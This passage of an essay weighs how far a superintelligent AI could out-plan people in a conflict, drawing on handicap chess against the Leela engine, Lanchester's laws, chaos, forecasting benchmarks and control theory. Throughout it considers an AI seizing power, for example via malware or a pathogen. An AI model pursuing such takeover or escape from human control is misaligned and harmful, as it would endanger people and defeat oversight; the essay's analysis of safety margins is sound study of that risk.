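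In faster games, Leela has beaten some of the best players in the world. The Spectator reported that Hikaru Nakamura, then ranked second, lost 14–2 with an extra knight. *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (Kaufman, 2025) reports that he then lost 9.5–4.5 with an extra rook, although he also had the advantage of moving first in eight of the 14 games. Larry Kaufman is a grandmaster who tunes the programs and runs them on his own computers, so he is not a neutral source, but most of the games are public. The table adds a match from *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024) and two that Blass and Kaufman discuss in *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (Blass, 2025). In the table, "3 min + 2 s" means three minutes for the whole game plus two seconds for each move.

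| Year | Leela's handicap | Opponent | Time for the human | Leela's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Knight | Aleksandr Lenderman | 15 min + 10 s | 15–3 |
| 2025 | Knight | Joel Benjamin | 60 min + 30 s | 3.5–4.5 |
| 2025 | Knight | Fabiano Caruana | 3 min + 2 s | 8.5–0.5 |
| 2025 | Knight | Hikaru Nakamura | Blitz (about 3 min) | 14–2 |
| 2025 | Rook | Hikaru Nakamura | 3 min + 2 s | 9.5–4.5 |
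| 2025 | Rook | Grandmasters in the world top 50 | Mostly 3 min + 2 s | 44.5–14.5 |
| 2025 | Rook | Jerusalem players (average 2166) | 90 min + 30 s | 22–9 |
| 2026 | Queen for a knight | Jeffery Xiong | 3 min + 1 s | 14–20 |

Some of these matches were informal. Kaufman (2025), in *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!*, says that Nakamura meant to play only three games at knight odds, then kept playing because he hoped for a second win, but did not get one. Nakamura also talked throughout, but he regularly wins online tournaments while talking.

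From the Jerusalem results, Leela Chess Zero estimates that a player rated about 2400 who starts with an extra rook would score evenly against Leela in long games, as would a player rated about 2600 who starts with an extra knight. Players with these ratings are strong professionals or close to it. At the start of 2025, the grandmaster Benjamin still won a long match against Leela with an extra knight, but only by a single point.

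The last row of the table comes from Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026). Kaufman offered $300 to the first strong titled player to come out ahead over 30 consecutive fast games in which Leela started without its queen and the human started without a knight. Leela scored over 86 per cent in the first 300 games, so he gave players an extra second per move. International masters and grandmasters then played more than 400 games at the slower speed. Xiong, one of the world's best fast players, eventually won the prize after finishing the first day behind. The runner-up lost 32–25, and almost no one else scored close to 30 per cent.

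Many of the challengers found it fairly easy to draw, because Leela would usually accept a repetition of moves while it was still far behind. In the forum thread about Nakamura's match, an amateur named Pablo Restrepo says he played Leela 14 times with an extra rook, winning none of the games and drawing five. In three draws that he posted, he blocked the board with a wall of pawns and then moved one piece back and forth, a knight in the first game and his king in the other two. For people who only needed to survive a conflict, a draw would be a success, so Leela's scores understate what the handicap would be worth to them. Presumably the developers could tune Leela to avoid more draws, but it would then lose more games.

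### How Leela wins from a lost position

Kaufman writes in *One million games by LeelaOddsBots* that the team trains each network that guides Leela's play on 100,000 to 500,000 games. The network plays with pieces missing against other networks that have learned to imitate people from records of human games. Another developer on the team adds that the network always plays the side with fewer pieces, so it learns strong play for that side and human play, including mistakes, for the other.

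The developers also had to change how Leela looks ahead. Joshi (2025), in *Search-contempt*, describes the problem. Leela builds a tree of possible moves and replies, and the standard method examines a reply more often the better it looks for the opponent. The longer the search runs, the more reliably it finds the reply that defeats each trap, and the lower it rates the trap. Joshi's method stops adjusting the opponent's replies after a fixed number of visits, *N*. From then on it picks reply *a* at random with probability

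$$P(a) = \frac{N(a)}{N}$$

where *N*(*a*) is how many of those first visits went to that reply. Leela's own moves still get the full search.

Suppose a trap gives Leela an 80 per cent chance of winning after the wrong reply and no chance after the right one. Suppose also that the first visits split 60 to 40 in favour of the right reply. The standard search soon gives nearly all its visits to the right reply and rates the trap close to zero. Search-contempt keeps the 60–40 split and rates the trap at 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32. If another move offers a 10 per cent chance whatever the reply, the standard search plays that move, while search-contempt sets the trap.

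Joshi tested both methods, each playing without a queen, against the same opponent. The first column of his results is the number of positions Leela examined before each move.

| Positions examined | Wins with standard search | Wins with search-contempt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 37% |
| 800 | 35% | 58% |
| 20,000 | 25% | 82% |

Past a certain point, looking further ahead made the standard search worse at beating this opponent. The search predicted a perfect opponent's moves more accurately, but the actual opponent was far from perfect. Joshi says search-contempt added about 150 rating points against people online.

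Leela also avoids even exchanges, for the same reason that titotal sought them. As Kaufman puts it, being behind by 9 to 8 is better than being behind by 5 to 4, whoever the opponent is. In Jerusalem, the players who won found ways to simplify the game, while those who lost usually overlooked something in a complicated position and then quickly lost their one-rook lead.

Leela's results make titotal's less reassuring. A planner that understands its opponents' mistakes needs much less material than one that is merely very good at the game. But Leela gained that understanding from hundreds of thousands of practice games against programs that imitate human players. An AI planning to seize power could learn about people from a vast amount of writing, but it would have no records of earlier AI takeovers, and could practice one only in a simulation that might be wrong.

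### Time to think and the skill to use an advantage

Leela does best when its opponents have little time. Kaufman reports in the Blass thread that in one-minute games without its queen, Leela won 338, drew 50 and lost 58 against players with Lichess ratings above 3000 at that speed. He says even the best players need an extra second per move, or two minutes instead of one, to come out ahead. Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024) put the program's strength without a queen between 2000 and 2700, depending on the time limit.

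More time helps Leela's human opponents because most of its wins depend on tricks that a good player would see given long enough. Leela gains nothing from a longer time limit because its developers cap the number of positions it examines. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) reports that Leela moved almost instantly in that match, while Benjamin had an hour. After three games the developers raised the cap by half, and Leela won one of the remaining games and drew four, though this could be a coincidence. These results show how much extra time helps a person whose opponent doesn't use any more of it, so they don't tell us how people would do if both sides thought for longer.

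Leela Chess Zero's results are only thin evidence that time matters more in odds games than in ordinary chess. Leela had a performance rating of 2909 in blitz games against top-50 grandmasters and 2321 in the long games in Jerusalem. The gap is 588 points, while the usual estimate of the difference between fast and slow play is 500. But according to the same report, Leela's performance rating rises with the strength of its opponents, and the grandmasters were much stronger than the Jerusalem field. Against only the titled players in Jerusalem, Leela's rating was 2417, which reduces the gap to 492, close to the usual estimate.

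How well people can use extra material depends even more on how good they are. titotal quotes Kaufman's estimate, made well before the Leela programs, that an extra knight is worth about 1,000 rating points when the weaker player is close to international master level. An 1800 player can probably give a knight to a 1400 player, and an 1100 player can give one to a 900 player. For an average eight-year-old, the knight is worth perhaps 50 points. Weak players lose pieces so often that starting with one more hardly matters. This is why titotal's father could play without his queen and still beat titotal as a child, while Stockfish could not do the same against titotal as an adult.

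*Allowing Differently Strong Chess Players to Play at An Equal Level* (Hintze, 2022) found something close to the opposite. Hintze had Stockfish play itself at 20 search depths with 21 different sets of missing pieces, and a missing piece lowered the ratings of the deeper-searching versions by less. He suggests this is partly because strong versions can more often save a draw. The study has not been peer-reviewed, and he warns that his results needed a lot of curve-fitting. Its weak players are also unlike human beginners, who constantly leave pieces where the opponent can simply take them. A shallow version of Stockfish rarely does this. Kaufman's estimate, though informal, is probably the better guide to human players because it describes them.

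If he is right, people can't assume they would get the full value of their resources in a conflict with an AI. For example, a government that controls the electricity grid gains little from it if it can't tell which data centre to cut off.

### Numbers against effectiveness in combat

For combat, there is a simple mathematical theory of how numbers trade against quality. The English engineer Frederick Lanchester published it in 1914. Let *A* and *B* be the numbers of units still fighting on each side. Each unit on side A puts α enemy units out of action per hour, and each unit on side B puts β out of action. Then

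$$\frac{dA}{dt} = -\beta B, \qquad \frac{dB}{dt} = -\alpha A$$

Dividing the first equation by the second gives *dA*/*dB* = β*B*/α*A*, or α*A dA* = β*B dB*. Integrating both sides shows that

$$\alpha A^2 - \beta B^2 = \text{constant}$$

throughout the battle. If both sides fight to the end, side A wins when α*A*² is larger than β*B*² at the start. This is Lanchester's square law. A side outnumbered 3 to 1 needs units more than 3² = 9 times as effective as the enemy's. The larger side both fires three times as many shots and has three times as many units to lose, and the two advantages multiply.

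Lanchester's linear law applies where losses on each side are proportional to the numbers on both:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = -\beta AB, \qquad \frac{dB}{dt} = -\alpha AB$$

Now *dA*/*dB* = β/α, so α*A* − β*B* stays constant, and the side outnumbered 3 to 1 needs only 3 times the effectiveness.

The square law fits aimed fire in the open, where every unit can shoot at any enemy and moves on to a new target after each hit. The linear law fits artillery shelling an area blindly, since a larger force in the same area gives the shells more to hit. It also fits hand-to-hand fighting in a narrow pass, where the extra soldiers have to wait their turn.

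Suppose 1,000 soldiers fight 3,000, and each of the 1,000 is four times as effective as an enemy soldier. Under the square law, the 1,000 all die and about 2,240 of the enemy survive. Under the linear law, the smaller side wins with 250 left. A better planner would therefore try to fight in the pass or catch the larger army in pieces. If the 3,000 arrive in three groups of 1,000, the smaller side needs only 3 times the effectiveness even under the square law. If they arrive in nine groups, it needs no advantage. Similarly, titotal's extra rook did nothing in the corner while Stockfish attacked with all its pieces.

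So planning helps mainly by changing how much of each side's force is fighting at any moment, and the larger side can plan to keep its forces together. If it succeeds, a side outnumbered 100 to 1 would need units 10,000 times as effective.

The laws leave out a great deal, including that armies usually retreat or surrender long before the last soldier falls. An AI might also avoid this kind of fight, for example by using malware or a pathogen. Both make copies of themselves, so the attacker would have more units after a day of fighting than it started with.

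### What carries over to a conflict with an AI

A large enough handicap in chess stops even the best player from winning, because a lone king cannot give checkmate. People can beat a strong engine with a much smaller handicap. In the comments on *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, a forum post about handicaps of two or more pieces, a reader who had played about 15 ordinary games in his life describes playing the chess engine Leela. He lost every game when only its queen was missing. When it had no bishops or knights, it took him about nine attempts to win. He thinks that far better search helps much less when there are few moves to search.

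The real-world equivalent of a lone king would be an AI that can neither act on anything nor talk to anyone, which would be useless to its owners. People who want useful work from a system they don't trust have to leave it some ability to act or communicate. The post presents odds chess as a tiny model of this problem.

Even experts misjudge the handicap needed. Nakamura expected a rook handicap to make much more difference than a knight handicap had. After the Jerusalem games, the Leela Chess Zero project valued a piece missing at the start of a game at 3 for a knight, 3.5 for a bishop, 4 for a rook and 8 for a queen, and argued that the traditional values apply only to endgames. By the new values, two bishops are worth 7 and a rook 4, which makes titotal's jump from 2 per cent to 50 per cent less surprising.

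The necessary handicap has also grown quickly. Marcogio9 reports that Komodo Dragon, an earlier engine, won 3, drew 8 and lost 10 games against grandmasters when it played without a knight. Leela won 14 of 18 against Lenderman at the same time limit. In February 2024, Leela Chess Zero's *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess* predicted that the rook-odds program would score about evenly in rapid games against players rated 2300 to 2500. By the end of 2025, it could do so in games that gave the human several times as long. Most of the gain came from better training and search, and a little came from a faster graphics card. Anyone who relied on a 2023 measurement of the handicap people needed would soon have been losing with that same handicap.

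*Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* points out that Leela plays as if against an average human, and could in principle improve by studying each opponent's past games to predict that person's mistakes. It predicts a moderate improvement rather than a huge one, and suggests that the existing figures may already overstate Leela's strength by a couple of hundred points.

Leela also has to play with almost only the pieces it starts with. A real AI could earn or steal more resources, or stay hidden until the balance had shifted. Its opponents could do things no chess player can, such as cutting off its power. Nobody knows how large a resource advantage would offset better play under these conditions, and the chess figures came only from playing the same handicaps thousands of times. People facing a superintelligence would have to choose their margin before the first conflict, and the record of the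 odds engines is a reason to make it much larger than earlier systems seemed to require.

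## Limits on predicting what a plan will do

A chess player knows exactly how a move will change the board and is uncertain only about the reply. Actions in the real world rarely have such predictable effects. Someone who bribes an official or spreads a rumour has to estimate what will follow, and an error in the estimate can grow with every later step. In some systems, errors grow so fast that no intelligence could predict more than a short way ahead. How much this would hold back a superintelligence depends on whether its plans would need longer-range predictions of such systems.

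### Twelve bounces of a pinball

In *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, Heninger (2023) considers a pinball table with three round discs at the corners of a triangle near the top. The player tries to keep the ball bouncing between the discs for as long as possible. In this idealised version, the table is flat, the ball rolls without friction, and it leaves each disc at the same angle it arrived. Each disc has radius *R*, and the gap between any two discs is at least *L*.

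Suppose the player's aim is off by a tiny distance *db*₀, so that the ball runs parallel to the intended path. If the intended path would pass a distance *b* from the disc's centre, the ball should strike the disc at an angle θ, where *b* = *R* sin θ. The error in *b* changes this angle by *d*θ = *db*₀/(*R* cos θ). The rebound doubles the change, so the actual and intended paths now separate at an angle of 2*d*θ. By the time the ball has travelled the distance *L* to the next disc, it is off course by at least

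$$db_1 \;\ge\; 2L\,d\theta \;=\; \frac{2L}{R\cos\theta}\,db_0 \;\ge\; \frac{2L}{R}\,db_0$$

because cos θ is never more than 1. The same thing happens at every disc, so after *N* bounces

$$db_N \;\ge\; \left(\frac{2L}{R}\right)^{N} db_0$$

With *L* = 5 cm and *R* = 2 cm, the error grows at least fivefold per bounce. An initial error of 10⁻¹⁰ metres, about the width of an atom, reaches 5¹² × 10⁻¹⁰ metres, or 2.4 cm, after 12 bounces. That is more than a disc's radius, so a ball aimed at the middle of the next disc could miss it completely. A faster computer would not help, since the player already knows the rules of motion exactly.

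Better aim helps very little. Making the launch a thousand times more precise adds only about four predictable bounces (log 1000/log 5). A player who can aim only to within a tenth of a millimetre, a million times the width of an atom, can still predict about three bounces.

Heninger's claim that quantum mechanics rules out a launch more precise than the width of an atom is probably too strict. The uncertainty principle allows much greater precision for an 80-gram ball, and by a rough calculation, the quantum limit is about 22 bounces. But that is only ten more bounces than atom-width precision allows, and gaining them would require a launch about ten million times more precise.

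Physicists call a system chaotic if small errors in predicting it grow exponentially. Every chaotic system has a prediction horizon, the time beyond which forecasts are no better than a simple baseline such as the long-run average. Better instruments extend the horizon, but each equal extension requires multiplying their precision by the same factor.

### The claim that long plans reward skill less

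In 2022, the computer scientists Barak and Edelman applied this idea to planning in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*. They accept that future AI systems could process information far better than people, but argue that this advantage would shrink as plans reached further into the future.

Their example is weather forecasting. For the next few days, a sophisticated computer model is much more accurate than a simple one. Further ahead, both models' forecasts move towards the average for the time of year, and the sophisticated model loses its advantage. They think economic forecasts behave in much the same way. In general, they expect the best possible forecast to require more skill the further ahead it looks, up to the prediction horizon, beyond which the best forecast is a rule of thumb that anyone can use.

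Barak and Edelman cite the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who used forecasting tournaments to identify a small group of unusually accurate amateurs known as superforecasters. Tetlock advises forecasters to spend their time on questions where effort improves their accuracy. These fall between "clocklike" questions, where a simple rule gets close to the right answer, and "cloud-like" ones, where even the best statistical models do no better than chance.

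Barak and Edelman conclude that an AI engineer would have a much bigger advantage over human engineers than an AI chief executive would have over human executives. People can test an engineer's bridge or program now, but they need years to find out whether a company's strategy works. Barak and Edelman also cite Swedish data in which chief executives score lower on cognitive tests than doctors do. They see little evidence that long sequences of moves and countermoves, too complex for people to follow, would work when so much depends on chance. They expect people to have their own AI tools for short-term work.

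The essay does not claim to have proved any of this, and its weather comparison has a weakness, because time is a poor measure of how hard something is to predict. Astronomers can predict eclipses centuries ahead, while nobody can predict the pinball's path a few seconds ahead. One reader of the essay objected that scientists make long-term plans too. The mathematician Richard Hamilton had an outline for proving the Poincaré conjecture, a famous problem about three-dimensional shapes, long before Grigori Perelman turned it into a proof. The plan took many years, but the mathematics did not change while people worked on it. A superintelligence might likewise prefer long plans made of steps with predictable results, such as designing a better chip.

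Another reader pointed out that an AI needs only one long-range strategy that gives it a large advantage, so Barak and Edelman would have to show that every such strategy fails. This is a good argument that a better planner *could* win, but a weaker argument that it probably would, because the AI would also have to distinguish the strategy that works from many that only look promising, and the prediction horizon makes that harder.

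### Predicting the lives of 15-year-olds

A planner trying to gain power would mostly have to predict people rather than physical systems like weather and pinballs. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes the Fragile Families Challenge, the largest test of how well anyone can do this.

The challenge used a long-running study of children born in large American cities around the year 2000. Researchers had gathered information about each family at the child's birth and at ages 1, 3, 5 and 9. They had also collected data at age 15 but had not yet released it. Salganik and his colleagues gave competing teams the earlier data, with 12,942 variables on each of 4,242 families, and asked them to predict six things about the families at age 15:

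- the child's school grades
- the child's "grit", or perseverance
- whether the family had been evicted
- how much material hardship it had suffered, such as going without food or medical care
- whether the child's main carer had lost a job
- whether the carer had taken part in job training

The teams saw the age-15 results for half of the families, so that they could train their models. The organisers then scored their predictions on families whose results nobody had seen, using

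$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}$$

where *y* is the true result for a family, *ŷ* the prediction and *ȳ* the average in the training data. A perfect set of predictions scores 1, and predicting the average for everyone scores 0.

In all, 160 teams submitted valid entries, many using complex machine-learning methods. The best scores were about 0.23 for material hardship, 0.19 for grades and 0.05 for each of the other four outcomes. A score of 0.23 means the typical error was only 12 per cent smaller than if the team had predicted the average for every family. At 0.05, it was about 2.5 per cent smaller. A simple model with four variables, three about the mother at the birth and one about the same or a similar outcome at age 9, did almost as well as the best entries. The teams also tended to go wrong on the same families, whatever method they used.

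These results are what Barak and Edelman would expect. Over six years, thousands of extra variables and much more sophisticated methods barely improved on the predictions of a very simple model. But the challenge had three times as many variables as families, and a method can't reliably learn subtle patterns from so few cases. The surveys also left out most of what happens in a child's life. The results show how little the best methods of the time could predict from these data. A superintelligence with better data might do much better.

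Often, too, a planner only needs to predict how a group will behave. For example, the number of evictions in a city changes fairly slowly from year to year, even though nobody can predict which families will lose their homes. Prediction is harder when a plan depends on one person, such as an officer who may or may not obey an order.

### How AI forecasters compare with people in 2026

Since the challenge, AI developers have built forecasting systems from large language models, which can read the news and reason about events without close precedent. ForecastBench, run by the nonprofit Forecasting Research Institute, compares such systems with superforecasters. Half of each system's score comes from "dataset questions" on subjects such as share prices, and half from "market questions" taken from prediction markets and forecasting sites, many of them about politics. Scores run from 0 to 100,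 and always answering "50 per cent" earns 50.

In April 2026, superforecasters still led AI on market questions by 80.3 to 75.8, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' forecasts, so it has an interest in the result. Three months later, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the leading AI system, from Cassi AI, had overtaken the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions. Overall, it was slightly behind, but the gap could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.41). Systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were also statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters.

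The comparison is less reliable than it looks, partly because the superforecasters made their forecasts in 2024 and the AI systems have answered different questions since then. The institute adjusts the scores for question difficulty, and it planned a new round with superforecasters for the autumn of 2026. *The copier line*, an analysis of the benchmark's market scores, points out that half of the superforecasters' overall score comes from 57 market questions and the other half from 521 dataset questions. It also reports that their published market score was 75.6 in August, almost five points lower than in April. They had made no new forecasts, so the adjustments had presumably changed.

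Some AI systems may also owe part of their score to other forecasters. Good Judgment cites an earlier test in which the language model GPT-4.5 received the current market forecasts along with the questions. Its answers correlated with those forecasts at 0.994. One superforecaster quoted in Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* also expects an AI system to pass the human mark by luck eventually, because developers enter new systems every two weeks.

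The forecasting site Metaculus offers a cleaner comparison because its professional forecasters and the AI systems answer the same questions. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compares a team of the ten best AI systems with a team of ten professionals, using a score on which zero is a tie. In the second quarter of 2025 the AI team scored −20, and *AI forecasting in 2026* gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of −28.6 to −11.4, so the professionals were clearly better. The AI team scored −1.25 in spring 2026 and −0.26 that summer, so the teams were practically tied. Even then, four of the ten professionals individually beat every AI system.

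In September 2026 an AI system won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting tournament open to everyone, for the first time. Other AI systems came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. The forecaster Robert de Neufville wrote in 2025 that language models could not compete with the best people on social and political questions. By August 2026 he thought they were close, though by then he was working with an AI forecasting company (de Neufville, 2026, *Tetlock Among the Machines*).

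The best AI systems are now about as good as the best human forecasters, at least on questions that resolve within weeks or months. Nobody yet knows how they compare over several years. ForecastBench has questions that look up to ten years ahead, but most of those that have resolved so far had the shortest time horizons. The results therefore can't test Barak and Edelman's claim about long plans.

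The best evidence on longer forecasts comes from human forecasters. According to Kaj Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, the superforecasters in Tetlock's project were more accurate about events 300 days away than the other participants were about events 100 days away. (Hindustan Times, citing a 2015 study that measured something slightly different, puts the second figure at 60 days.) A moderate difference in skill was therefore enough to extend useful forecasts at least threefold. On the pinball table, someone who could foresee four bounces would need to aim about 400,000 times more precisely to foresee twelve. Ordinary forecasters evidently had much more room to improve at predicting world events than a pinball player has at predicting bounces.

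Planners also need to predict what will happen if they take a particular action, which is harder than answering the questions most forecasting tournaments ask. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reported in November 2026 that AI systems had done significantly worse on such conditional questions in a test by the Forecasting Research Institute about a year earlier. Researchers at the institute thought the systems were still behind top superforecasters on these questions.

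Even a correct conditional forecast can mislead a planner. People who hire bodyguards are more likely than others to be attacked, because people in danger hire bodyguards. A forecaster who hears only that someone has a bodyguard should therefore raise their estimate of the chance of an attack. But a politician who dismissed his bodyguards to lower that chance would make himself easier to attack.

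Long-range forecasting is also hard to learn. Sotala cites research showing that people become real experts in jobs with quick, clear feedback, such as weather forecasting, but often not in jobs without it, such as intelligence analysis. Someone who forecasts ten years ahead gets very little feedback in a career. AI systems may have an advantage. As Hindustan Times explains, developers can give a system only the information available at some past date, ask it what happened next, and repeat the exercise as often as they like. This works only if the answer was not in the system's training data.

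### Using control instead of prediction

Heninger acknowledges an obvious objection to his argument, that some people are very good at pinball. He explains that they catch the ball on a flipper and then aim it up a ramp that scores points and returns it to the flippers, which keeps it out of the part of the table where its motion is chaotic. He concludes that chaos still limits how good they can get.

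Critics reply that he has not shown that such a ceiling exists. If a player never needs to predict more than one shot up a ramp, the twelve-bounce limit doesn't affect the score, and a good enough player can keep scoring until they get tired. The critics are right about pinball, but whether their argument applies to a struggle for power depends on whether the planner can find a strategy that requires as little prediction as the ramp shot. Someone staging a coup can prepare for years in predictable ways, but must still get through a few hours that are hard to predict because every general is waiting to see what the others do.

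A second reply is that people can often control a system they can't predict. A double pendulum, which is one rod hinged to the end of another, moves chaotically after a hard push. Yet it will stand upright, balanced on its pivot, if a motor shakes the pivot up and down fast enough. For a single light rod of length ℓ with a weight at the end, the condition is

$$a^2\omega^2 > 2g\ell$$

where *a* is how far the pivot moves to each side of its middle position, ω is the frequency of the shaking in radians per second, and *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. A 10 cm rod whose pivot moves 1 cm each way needs about 22 shakes per second. A double pendulum needs faster shaking, but the method is the same. The motor needs no information about which way the pendulum is about to fall. In the same way, a government that keeps enough troops in a city does not need to predict where a riot would start.

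Where brute force is not available, feedback can often do the job. A driver does not plan every movement of the steering wheel before setting off, because it is enough to see where the car is heading and correct it. The physicists Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd worked out how much such observation can help in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* (2000). They measure uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin toss. Their result is

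$$\Delta H_{\text{closed}} \;\le\; \Delta H_{\text{open}} + I$$

The left side is how much uncertainty about the system's final state a controller can remove if it observes the system first. Δ*H*<sub>open</sub> is the most that any controller could remove without observing the system, and *I* is the information the controller gains by observing it. Each bit of information therefore lets the controller remove at most one extra bit of uncertainty.

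Suppose a coin under a cup is equally likely to be heads or tails, and someone who wants heads can either turn it over or leave it alone. Without looking, they can't reduce the uncertainty about which side ends up on top. One look provides one bit, which is enough to remove all of that uncertainty. If the look gives the right answer only 90 per cent of the time, it provides 0.53 bits, and at least 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain however clever the person is. But if the coin is magnetic and the person has a magnet that always pulls it heads up, they can get heads without looking.

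Under Touchette and Lloyd's bound, a superintelligence that can't observe a system and has no equivalent of the magnet can't reliably steer that system, however well it reasons. An AI that released a pathogen and then lost contact with the outside world would be in roughly this position.

But a controller can satisfy the bound without predicting far ahead. On Heninger's table, the error grows fivefold with each bounce, so a player who could nudge the ball after every bounce would need only about 2.3 bits (log₂ 5) of new information each time. A camera that can locate the ball to within a millimetre across the 4 cm width of a disc provides more than 5 bits. Without nudges, the player would have to get the launch right to about 700 decimal places to keep the ball bouncing a thousand times.

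The bound also doesn't account for whether the controller wants the final state. Smashing the pinball machine removes most of the uncertainty about where the ball will be. An AI that only wanted to destroy something might therefore need much less information than one that wanted to run it.

Control also has limits, because corrections have to come faster than the errors grow, be strong enough, and be made in the right place. John von Neumann, who helped to start computer weather forecasting, hoped that people would learn to control the weather through small, well-chosen disturbances. Decades later, nobody can do this, because errors begin in too many places in the atmosphere, and people can neither observe nor influence most of them. Correcting a secret plan is also difficult, because each correction gives someone another chance to notice it.

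The last reply is that if chaos made planning useless, people could not plan either, yet they have landed on the Moon and eradicated smallpox. Either the successful plans avoided the chaos or people corrected their mistakes along the way, and a superintelligence could do both. This is a good answer to the claim that chaos makes a takeover impossible, but it does not refute Barak and Edelman, who say only that extra skill is worth less and less as plans get longer. Their claim could be true even if people had already used most of the predictability in the world.

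### How much is left to predict

The main disagreement is about how much predictable structure in the world people have not yet found. If there is little, a superintelligence would overtake human planners but soon reach the same limits they face. If there is a lot, it could make reliable plans in situations that look hopelessly uncertain to people.

Sotala accepts that the limits are real but thinks they are well above human level. One of his reasons is that experts can handle only about three causes and six steps when they imagine a course of events. Computer models already handle thousands of variables, though nobody can yet easily combine models of very different things. Another reason is that the limit has moved before. Weather forecasting was mostly guesswork until meteorologists had a good theory, and a more capable forecaster might find patterns in what looks like pure chance to people.

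He also thinks a planner doesn't need to predict the most surprising events. Superforecasters showed no ability to foresee attacks like those of 11 September 2001. Once such an attack had happened, they could forecast whether the United States would threaten the Taliban and whether the Taliban would give in. An AI with the best understanding of people's reactions could wait for a crisis and then make better use of it than anyone else.

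Sotala suggests that individuals' behaviour could become much more predictable, and points to programs that judged people's personalities from their Facebook "likes" slightly better than their friends could. However, those programs estimated traits that people already had. The Fragile Families teams had to predict what would happen to people years later, and they did badly despite having much more information. Knowing someone's character well may not help much in predicting whether they will lose a job.

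The most direct attempt to estimate how much forecasting can still improve comes from a dispute between Daniel Reeves and Scott Alexander, which Alexander describes in Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*. Reeves argues that there may be little room for improvement. He co-wrote a 2010 study in which prediction markets' errors were only 3 per cent smaller than a simple statistical model's for sports results, and 6 per cent smaller for films' box-office takings. If the combined knowledge of everyone betting adds so little, most of the remaining error may be due to chance.

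Alexander replies that 3 per cent is a lot in sport, because leagues work hard to keep matches uncertain. The simple model, which used the teams' past results, did 0.8 percentage points better than an even simpler one based only on which team was playing at home. The markets did better by another 0.4 points. That second improvement is half as large as the one from knowing how good the two teams were. World politics also seems more predictable than sport. On the usual measure of forecasting error, professional forecasters on Metaculus improve on a basic guess by about three times as much as the sports markets did.

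Alexander estimates how good AI systems might become at forecasting, using a scale on which an average person scores 0, professional superforecasters about 35, the best human team 40 to 50, and a perfect forecaster 100. If AI systems beat the best people by as much as prediction markets beat simple models, they would reach about 56. If they beat the best human team by as much as that team says it beat earlier superforecasters, they would reach about 65. Alexander calls these numbers rough, and some are guesses. He puts the chance that AI systems will become much better than the best human forecasters at about 70 per cent, and expects the answer to be clear within a year or two.

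Between June and September 2026, the AI forecasting company FutureSearch made 6 per cent on $100,000 that it bet against market prices it thought were wrong. A few months of profit for one company is weak evidence, but if many such companies kept profiting for years, that would clearly show that market prices were missing something predictable.

Even that would mostly be evidence about the questions that people bet on. A planner seeking power would care more about predicting particular people, such as which official would take a bribe or which engineer would report something odd. A better test of that would be to repeat the Fragile Families Challenge with current AI systems, far more families and far more information about each. If the best score for job loss rose from 0.05 to 0.5, people would have been missing a great deal. If it stayed below 0.1, Barak and Edelman's view would look much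 stronger.

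## Limits on finding the best plan and carrying it out

Even a planner that could predict the exact effect of each action would have to find a good sequence of actions among an enormous number of bad ones. It might lack facts the plan depended on. It would also have to carry out the plan without a fatal mistake.

### Too many plans to check

A planner that chooses among 10 options at each of 20 steps has 10²⁰ possible plans. A computer that checked a billion plans a second would need more than 3,000 years to check them all, and adding a 21st step would raise that to more than 30,000 years. In general, *b* options at each of *n* steps give *bⁿ* plans, so the number of plans grows exponentially with the number of steps.

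The best plan can be easy to find even among a huge number of plans. A satnav finds the shortest route across a country in a moment, although the number of possible routes is astronomical. Once it finds a shorter way to some junction, it can discard every route that reaches the junction by a longer one. For other problems, nobody knows a method this fast. The most famous is the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through every city on a list.

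The travelling salesman problem is NP-hard, which means that a fast method for solving it would also give a fast method for every problem whose solutions are quick to check. A method is fast in this sense if its work grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square or cube. Nobody has found a fast method for any NP-hard problem, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. This conjecture, written as P ≠ NP, has not been proved.

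The table shows how much larger a problem a faster computer could solve in the same time.

| How the work grows with size *n* | Computer 1,000 times faster | Computer 1,000,000 times faster |
|---|---|---|
| *n*² | 32 times larger | 1,000 times larger |
| *n*³ | 10 times larger | 100 times larger |
| 2ⁿ | 10 steps longer | 20 steps longer |
| 10ⁿ | 3 steps longer | 6 steps longer |

Good judgement can help far more than speed. If a planner could dismiss eight of the ten options at every step, only about a million (2²⁰) plans would remain, and the same computer could check them in a thousandth of a second. But the judgement has to be very good, because a planner that wrongly dismissed the right option one time in a hundred would miss the best 20-step plan 18 per cent of the time.

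### Whether much better solutions exist

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel thinks that on many problems even perfect judgement would find nothing much better than what people already do. In *Superintelligence faces a no-win scenario*, he imagines an AI 100 times smarter than a person at everything people work on. He argues that in a world of chaos, limited data and P ≠ NP, some problems have no solution orders of magnitude more efficient than the known ones, so more intelligence wouldn't find one.

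Hoel then describes a game, Conquer the World, in which a lone agent has to conquer every nation without dying. He thinks no strategy can win it consistently. He compares it to a match in the computer war game StarCraft where one player starts with a single drone against an opponent with bases all over the map. Even in an otherwise equal match, he expects that a 30-second head start would probably let great human players consistently beat a superintelligence, though nobody has played such a match.

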